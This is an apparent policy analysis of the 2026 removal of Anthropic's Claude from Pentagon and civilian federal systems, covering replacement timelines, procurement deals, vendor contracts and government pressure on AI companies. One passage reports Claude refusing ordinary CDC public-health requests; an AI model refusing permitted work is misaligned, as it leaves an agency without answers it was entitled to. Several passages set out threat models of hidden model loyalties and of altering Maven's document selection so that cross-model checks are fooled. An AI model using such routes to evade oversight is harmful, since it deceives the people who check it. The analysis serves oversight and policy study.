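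Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, expected recertification to be the slowest part. A new system on a classified or military network needs security approval, which Saunders said could take 12 to 18 months for a replacement. Maven also needed rebuilding, because developers had used Claude Code to create many of its prompts and workflows. One person Reuters interviewed said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

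Users also have to learn what mistakes a new model makes. After months of working with Claude, they know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, worried in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that operators would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones. Users are therefore probably worse at noticing a model's problems in the first few months after a switch. This would help an attacker who had planted a hidden bias in the replacement, since users would assume that odd answers were just how the new model behaved.

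The department began looking for a substitute almost at once. From early March, 25 heavy AI users in five regional commands compared models from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results when they adapted their prompts to each model. A senior official said there had been less resistance to the alternatives than expected, but gave no scores or rankings. A trial like this can show which model people like working with, but it is too small and too focused on usefulness to show whether a model has a hidden loyalty.

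Parts of the military moved away from Anthropic's models at different speeds. By 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel was saying that the service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In late June, DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, a Defense Department agency, had only just lost access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. Officials had treated the Mythos line as a special case because its models were good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's AI work, had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" while still insisting that Anthropic was a supply chain risk (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

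On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. All of the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago", and the rest was due to follow by the end of the month. The department had narrowly missed its own deadline, which fell a week earlier, six months after the designation, but it had done far better than Saunders' estimate for replacing a certified system. It probably helped that Palantir had designed its software to work with different models, and that OpenAI and xAI had agreed terms for classified work before the removal started.

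Michael's 90% figure is hard to interpret because Vincent reports no breakdown of it, and it could refer to systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% might be small programs that nobody had moved yet, or the ones that were hardest to move. Michael also had an incentive to present the change as a success. He said that troops on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. Users had told Reuters the opposite in March. Both accounts may be accurate, because the competing models had since improved and the people who complained in March had barely tried them.

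It is still uncertain whether the department finished by the end of September. On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to as evidence of the struggle date from March, when the removal had only just begun, so they are not good evidence against what Michael said six months later. Their doubt about the replacement is more persuasive, because a department can move every workload to a new model and still do some of the work less well, and the Pentagon has published no comparison that would settle the question. A return to Claude became less likely in late September, when an appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), although a district judge had ruled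 for Anthropic a month before.

The best estimate of replacement time on classified networks is therefore about six or seven months for nearly everything, and less for Maven. Bringing ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil took a similar time. Conditions were favourable, however, because the department had chosen the moment, three other vendors wanted the work, and Claude kept running until its successor was ready. If officials had discovered that Claude was serving someone else's interests, they could have switched it off the same day, but analysts would then have spent months with Excel or a substitute that nobody had finished testing. In the middle of a war, commanders might well have delayed the shutdown until they were certain of the hidden loyalty, which is hard to confirm.

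### Why Michael called it a mistake

Michael said in September that the Pentagon's reliance on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute with Anthropic. He argued that the leading vendor changes every month or even every week, so troops would have been stuck with inferior software if that model had fallen behind. In the spring he had explained that the department could not simply turn on a few others, because classified networks are heavily protected and fitting a model into them takes a lot of work. He promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model.

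Wanting the best tool for each job is a sound reason to buy from several vendors, but it also means that each job goes to whichever model does it best. A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was good for searching and ChatGPT for work with text. Michael has described similar differences, with Claude and OpenAI's Codex good at coding and Gemini promising for robotics. The department as a whole uses three models, but a given task may still depend on one. Someone who wanted to corrupt intelligence summaries would then need to compromise only the model that produces them, not the one used for coding.

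To catch a hidden loyalty, the department would have to compare models on the same sensitive task. Warren asked Hegseth how the department chooses a model for a given use, and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy and soundness of different providers' models on that use. The answers would be a better measure of the department's exposure than the number of companies it has signed. The March trial shows that the department can make such comparisons, since testers gave different models identical prompts and got different answers. They treated the differences as a matter of prompting and preference, which was reasonable for what they wanted to know.

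Having several vendors does help with the more ordinary danger that one withdraws or falls behind. If OpenAI withdrew, Maven's users could switch to Grok, which some have already tried, whereas in February they had no comparable alternative.

### The platform that stayed

While the department changed models, it made a longer commitment to the platform that uses them. On 9 March, six days after Hegseth designated Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system, the Joint Fires Network. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already passed $1 billion in May 2025.

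Because Palantir owns Maven, the department could order Claude's removal but depended on Palantir to carry it out. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that its products were integrated with Anthropic's and would probably be integrated with other models in future. Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, and the speed of the change suggests that this is largely true. Being able to switch models benefits the government because no model vendor can gain leverage by threatening to withdraw from Maven. It also strengthens Palantir, which keeps its role and loses little when the model changes.

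Adding more models to a platform does not protect against a change in the platform itself. If someone with access to Maven's software altered the step that selects documents for the language model, so that reports about a certain unit never came up, ChatGPT and Grok would both receive the same incomplete file. An officer who compared their answers to check for bias would find that they agreed and be reassured. Because every combatant command uses Maven, the alteration could reach all of them. By the test in the previous section, Palantir comes closer to being a single point of control over military AI than any company whose models it carries.

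Palantir can connect outside products to Maven, and in March it published an example in which an external AI system detected the objects, so not everything the user sees comes from Palantir's own programs. Analysts are responsible for checking the vision models' labels, and a person orders each strike. A crude change, such as a target in the wrong place, would probably be noticed quickly, but officers are much less likely to notice that a report is missing.

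Inside the government, oversight of Maven has become more concentrated. The CDAO used to pay for the licences and manage the text-based functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled the imagery work. Feinberg's memo transferred oversight of the whole platform to the CDAO, and so to Michael, within 30 days, and asked Michael to consider where Maven should sit permanently. The chain of command that already bought the models and ran GenAI.mil thus took on the targeting platform. This should make it easier to fix problems and replace a vendor. But if someone at the top of that chain ordered a system to be altered, nearly everyone in a position to notice would work for that person.

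Nobody has measured how long it would take to replace Palantir. The only precedent is Google's departure in 2018, when Maven was a year old and much less widely used. A successor would have to reconnect the data sources, rebuild the workflows and retrain tens of thousands of users. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in March that work now done in Maven had once needed eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000 people. A headquarters with so few staff could not quickly do without the software.

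## Civilian agencies and the removal of Claude in February 2026

The Pentagon took more than six months to remove Claude, but many civilian agencies did it within a week. Claude was probably less important to them than to the military's Maven users, and many had received it only a few months earlier for almost nothing.

### The OneGov agreements

GSA negotiated these prices in August 2025 as part of OneGov. On 6 August GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. The same product had cost $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. On 12 August GSA (2025) offered Claude for $1 to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, and on 21 August GSA (2025) added Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency. Reports differ on whether the nominal $1 price for Claude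 covered a whole agency or a single user.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov. A GSA official said about 3.4 million people had access (FedScoop, *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, 2026), though probably far fewer used it. OpenAI counted over a million users, including state and local government users. GSA (2026) estimates that the AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it says now have access. That is twice the old price of a ChatGPT licence, so the estimate probably includes many licences that agencies would not have bought at full price.

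Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the real costs of such offers come later (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). A $1 price makes a purchase look harmless, so an agency accepts it without working out what leaving would involve. Staff then store projects in the product and build their routines around it. The software doesn't stop them from moving to a competitor, but after a year most would rather pay than start again. Tillipman calls this behavioural lock-in, and said she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that held her own projects. Federal purchasing rules also warn that a supplier who sells below cost at first may have the stronger position at renewal.

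Staff who lose a tool may also keep using it privately. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools their organisation had not approved. An agency that bans a model could therefore lose its record of how employees use it while they continue to do so.

Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, also bases her case for OneGov on bargaining power. She argues that when dozens of agencies buy separately, each gets different terms and none can negotiate on behalf of the whole government. The renewals in autumn 2026 provided some evidence of who was right.

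| Vendor | First price | End of the first offer | Terms that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off usage charges for 27 months |
| Anthropic | $1 | 30 September, extended to the end of October | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 30 September, extended to 15 November | The same price until 28 February 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a fragment of text, so agencies pay for much of what they had been getting almost free, as Tillipman predicted. Agencies still get large discounts. Neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic agreement requires a minimum purchase, and an agency can leave either vendor without a penalty. Google has so far kept its old price through two extensions, the second reported in Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

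Budgeting is harder, however. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors do not make clear how they calculate token use. A few heavy users can also run up most of an agency's bill. Vendors set the prices that the discounts apply to. It is too early to know how many agencies will cut back when the bills arrive.

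### USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 and let agencies use it free for the first year. In September 2026 GSA began charging a platform fee plus usage costs, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

In Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, described what agencies get by paying for USAi. An agency that wants to run a model itself can spend months on the security approval alone. GSA handles the approval, purchasing and testing once for all agencies, so that each can "just rapidly turn the key".

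USAi users can switch vendors by choosing a different model from the menu. But the platform also lets one agency remove a vendor for everyone, and an agency that has relied on GSA's approvals may have no approved access of its own to the removed model. Palmer said that GSA was moving from small pilots to wider operational use. If so, removing a model from USAi in 2027 would interrupt more work than removing Claude did in February 2026.

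### The week after the directive

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reconstructed the agencies' response from their announcements and internal messages.

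According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the shared platform, that day and took the company off its Multiple Award Schedule, the main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts and the usual way for agencies to buy Claude. The official in charge of purchasing also said that the OneGov agreement, which had given agencies a discount, was over.

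Many agencies had their own Claude accounts, which they had to close themselves. The Office of Personnel Management, which had been piloting Claude, blocked access immediately. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, "per POTUS".

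The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to its entire staff only in December. FedScoop reported that the department now told employees it would disable Claude but keep their user histories. The following Monday, it instructed them to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it had announced the removal before finding out which work depended on Claude.

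On the Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude. On Monday the Treasury Secretary announced that the department was ending its use of Claude, and it had removed the models from its systems by the end of the week. Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday pending further guidance. The Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and parts of the Commerce Department also removed Claude. NASA cut off at least some access, a month after its Jet Propulsion Laboratory had announced the first AI-planned drive on Mars, which Claude had helped with. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any project it funded that used Anthropic's models.

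Trump had allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" to phase Claude out. Other agencies that used it heavily could have argued that this covered them, but few seem to have tried. They may have depended on it less, or their leaders may not have wanted to look slow to comply. A company that used Claude in a contract with the Food and Drug Administration also replaced it with a competitor's model, so the order affected some contractors' work as well as the agencies' own use.

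The President cut off civilian agencies' use of Claude against Anthropic's wishes. He needed no access to the model or to a government computer, because at least thirteen agencies acted on a social media post. The removal was public, which makes it very different from a covert change to a model.

A legitimate government needs to be able to drop a vendor this quickly. If auditors found a secret loyalty in a model, the Treasury should be able to stop using it without waiting for lawyers to review the contract. But a president trying to seize power could use the same process to remove a model that refused unlawful requests and keep those that complied. The remaining vendors would also learn that refusing could lose them government business. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. GSA also writes the system prompt for USAi's chat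 window, in addition to choosing the models, so a president could order a change to the prompt that ordinary users would be much less likely to notice than the disappearance of Claude.

### What the courts restored

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped agencies from carrying out the order. GSA then withdrew its February announcement and promised to restore Anthropic's models to its own chat tool, its services for other agencies and its purchasing schedule (GSA, 2026). The cut-off had lasted about four weeks, which is fast for a federal court but longer than a coup usually takes.

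In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, which Anthropic had challenged in a separate case, MeriTalk reported. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, but defence contractors could not use it in their work for the Pentagon.

The evidence that other agencies followed GSA is mostly indirect. In her August ruling, Lin mentioned news reports from around April that NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and that the White House budget office was preparing for agencies to use it. She also noted that the government had been complying with her injunction for more than five months. In September Anthropic extended the OneGov agreement, which GSA had declared over in February. By October Health and Human Services had given Anthropic a contract without competition, and Wilkinson described the company's relations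 with agencies outside the Pentagon as apparently solid.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on its free speech and due process claims against every agency that had acted on the order. She also upheld a narrower claim, that agencies had issued orders the law did not authorise, against eight civilian agencies: Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She rejected the narrower claim against Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Commerce, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA because Anthropic had not shown that their actions were final. Under her ruling, every agency can still end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Lin had unusually clear evidence of the agencies' motives because several had written that they were following the President's order. It would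 be much harder to challenge an agency that dropped a vendor quietly and cited price or performance.

### Refusals at the CDC

A vendor can also affect public work without intending to. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, the version Anthropic made for national security users.

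The commercial version had three layers of protection: Anthropic's training of the model's behavior, separate safeguards that could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy listing what customers agreed not to do. The usage policy could not itself block a request, so the refusals must have come from the training or the safeguards. A public health agency routinely asks about dangerous diseases, and some of its questions may closely resemble those that safeguards for the general public are meant to stop.

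Anthropic helped fix the problem once it learned of it. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode in their case against the company, but Lin found no sign that the CDC had suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

The harm was small, and the CDC could see that it was not getting answers. But Anthropic had chosen the settings for millions of customers, and those settings determined what a federal health agency could do with the model. The CDC needed Anthropic's help to change them. If the model had left out certain information by default instead of refusing, the CDC might not have noticed the problem.

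### Federal rules on model behaviour

The government has also begun to set its own requirements for how models behave. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, Vought told agencies how to apply them. The policy was still active in October 2026, when the Pentagon's contracting office sent acquisition leaders its own guidance on the two principles, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

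GSA tried to turn the principles into contract terms. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, a week after the order against Anthropic. It would have required a model to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example. Contractors would also have had to carry out, as far as possible, any AI directives that the budget office issued later in the contract, so they would have agreed to change their models' behaviour in ways that nobody had yet specified.

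The draft also prohibited an AI system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. This rule would have prohibited the CDC's refusals if a separate filter had caused them, but Anthropic could probably have left them in place if they came from training. By the same reasoning, a vendor could have kept a trained refusal to help overthrow the government.

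Officials could test the system at any time on the government's own benchmarks, without showing the vendor the questions. This would help them find a hidden loyalty, because a vendor cannot prepare a model for a test it has not seen. But officials could also use these tests to look for "unsolicited ideological content", and could suspend the system until the vendor fixed any problems. If an agency cancelled the contract because the model violated the neutrality principles, the vendor would have to pay reasonable costs of removing the model.

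After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). A revised draft in June pulled back from the broad licence that had contained the rule on refusals, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The draft also capped what vendors would pay for removal and gave them written notice and a chance to fix problems before cancellation.

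GSA cut the list of principles from the final clause, which has been mandatory for new contracts since October. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, although agencies may still ask contractors how they test for compliance with the principles. Will (2026) collected reactions from lawyers and advocacy groups in *‘Hallelujah’*. Tillipman, whose response gave the article its title, thought the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the result was better balanced but still left an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

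The government also kept its right to test for unsolicited ideological content. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could apply it to whatever content they disliked. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to guess what officials dislike and train its model to avoid it. If it sells the same model to the public, its other customers would get that change too.

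## Contracts for any lawful use

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, but did not supply the wording. It also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

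Under an any-lawful-use term, the vendor gives up its own list of forbidden uses, and the customer may do anything the law doesn't forbid. The government therefore decides which uses are permitted, and its lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful. When the work is classified, few outsiders can dispute their judgment. There is also little law on some subjects. Warren points out that no statute prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that the department regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

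Civilian agencies nearly got a similar term. In a March draft clause, GSA asked for an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose", according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026), but it pulled back from this in June.

Other parts of Hegseth's memo could reduce scrutiny of new models. He wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department took far longer than 30 days to add ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, though updating a model from an approved vendor should be quicker. If the department does meet the target, testers will have very little time to look for a hidden loyalty.

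### What each vendor agreed to

The department had made the same demand of Anthropic before the memo, telling it in autumn 2025 to remove all usage restrictions while the two were discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's policy for defence work was already looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

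Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. His objection on surveillance would therefore remain until the law changed, even if better models resolved his objection on weapons.

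Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it would have struggled to discover a breach of either limit. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

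OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract text, which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

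The published contract language is narrower than those red lines. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the department could apparently narrow the prohibition by changing its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, and that later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines that claim under contract law. The published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim, because a sentence about testing cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date. This could soon matter, because in June President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review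 it every year.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added to their contract that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The addition also bans deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies, which closes a gap. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that picks up Americans by accident or as a by-product, and Warren later asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow it. OpenAI said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

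OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It says that its models will run only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances will stay involved. It also says it can run and update classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses. If so, OpenAI can detect and stop some breaches that Anthropic could not. It can also change how its system behaves on a classified network after delivery, and a plotter inside the company would want that ability.

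Google followed in late April. A source confirmed to Axios that the company had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). The Information reported more detailed terms, but Reuters could not verify its report. Under those terms, Google's model is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Tom's Hardware reported that Google also agreed to help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

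Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His complaint seems fair if the reported wording is accurate. A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that giving the government access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Google can still turn down work, and in February it left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But it gave up its say in how the department uses a model it has already supplied.

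xAI had accepted the term for classified systems by 23 February, according to a defence official quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

| Vendor | Permitted uses | Known limits | Who controls the safety settings | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until the break) | Those its usage policy allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic before delivery; it had no access afterwards | Court records |
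| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account | Published extracts; a partly censored contract |
| Google | All lawful uses | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons discouraged without human oversight | Google, which must help adjust them on request | Press reports |
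| xAI | All lawful uses | None known | Unknown | An official's statement to the press |

### What the contracts still hide

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily censored. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February contains a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies may have oversight rights in their contracts covering classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

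In one of the released documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version of the contract. OpenAI says that version was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement leaves it out. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that that version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

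By OpenAI's own account, the department at least proposed the clause. The clause would go further than an any-lawful-use term because a vendor might have to retrain its model to comply. A count of refusals also doesn't distinguish a model that needlessly refuses to discuss explosives from one that refuses to help officials cancel an election.

All four of the 2025 agreements also require the vendors to give the department forecasts of the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is especially strong for secret loyalties, because a chief executive who had ordered one would be very unlikely to include it in the forecast.

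Members of Congress have not seen much more than the public. In her July letter, Warren asked for the full text of the agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the department had offered other companies narrower terms that it had refused to offer Anthropic. OpenAI says it asked the department to make OpenAI's terms available to every lab.

### How the government can press a vendor

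The department used competition between the vendors to pressure them. Axios reported in mid-February that the department was pushing four leading labs to accept the same "all lawful purposes" standard. An official was confident that OpenAI and Google would agree, but people familiar with the talks told Axios this was much less certain. On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that the department had many other vendors, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. By the end of April, xAI, OpenAI and Google had all signed. Some officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way too, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.

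At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. He would then have declared Anthropic essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. The district court later noted that calling Anthropic essential to national security fitted poorly with calling it a threat to national security.

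Hegseth chose the designation. It is uncertain whether the government could have used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its model on terms the company had rejected. Because the two restrictions existed only in the contract, Anthropic might not have had to change Claude itself. An order to retrain a model that refused certain tasks would be a much bigger step, and engineers would have to carry it out.

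In June, the President broadened the threat of losing contracts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This applies even if the company is only a subcontractor, but agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Under one of those policies, no company may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national security staff depend on.

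This policy addresses the risk of a vendor using its position against the government. It also seems to limit OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety software, since a major update to the classifiers could count as a material modification. But the memo doesn't stop officials from approving a harmful change themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes between who controls a deployed system and what that system may lawfully do, and the ban on vendor interference covers only the first.

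The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) notes that the memo does not require agencies to adopt the Pentagon's any-lawful-use standard, so the CIA, for example, could still accept a vendor's restrictions. The memo forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance, but states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memo of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

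### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, a week after the memo, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

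Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter had not told the company to cut off Americans. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The stated concern was cyberattacks, not the terms of military contracts. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' guardrails and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details. Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order and argued that other public models could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe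 models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Mayer Brown says that before this order Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that it had said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

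On 14 June, cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the restriction. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, reported more than 30 signatories, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Google. They argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". According to DIGIT, they disagreed about whether AI needed regulation, but wanted any rules to come from a "democratic rule-making process" and to give companies time to fix problems.

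Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restriction had lasted 18 days. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. It isn't clear whether the industry letter influenced the decision.

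There is no sign that Lutnick asked for anything improper. But one letter from a cabinet secretary caused a company to withdraw its best products worldwide within hours. The government did not publish the letter at the time, and the two sides then negotiated in private. A president who wanted a hidden change to a model could apply pressure in the same way. The company would lose money every day it held out, and the public would already have heard a plausible security reason for the talks.

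### Would more vendors restrain a government?

Officials argue that elected leaders must decide how the military uses AI. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and his June memo describes an unbroken chain of accountability from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a supplier will not object halfway through. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company may refuse to sell its product for particular uses.

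The officials' argument is strong as long as the government obeys the law. If the government breaks the law, an any-lawful-use term still excludes unlawful uses on paper, and OpenAI says it could end its contract over a violation. But OpenAI would first have to find out about the violation, and it might then have to dispute the government's reading of the law in court.

Critics reply that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation. The parties can change a contract in private, as OpenAI and the department did when they amended theirs within days. That amendment made the contract stricter, but a later one could loosen it without outsiders knowing. Congress can also weaken a statute, but only by a public vote. An American under surveillance by the department also probably could not sue to enforce OpenAI's contract.

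Adding vendors does little to solve this problem and may make it worse. Suppose each vendor has an even chance of refusing an abusive order and decides independently of the others. A government with one vendor would be refused half the time, but a government with three interchangeable vendors would be blocked only if all three refused, which would happen one time in eight. These numbers are only an illustration, because real vendors influence one another. One company's refusal could encourage the others to refuse, or its punishment could frighten them into complying. In 2026, one of the four vendors refused and the other three signed.

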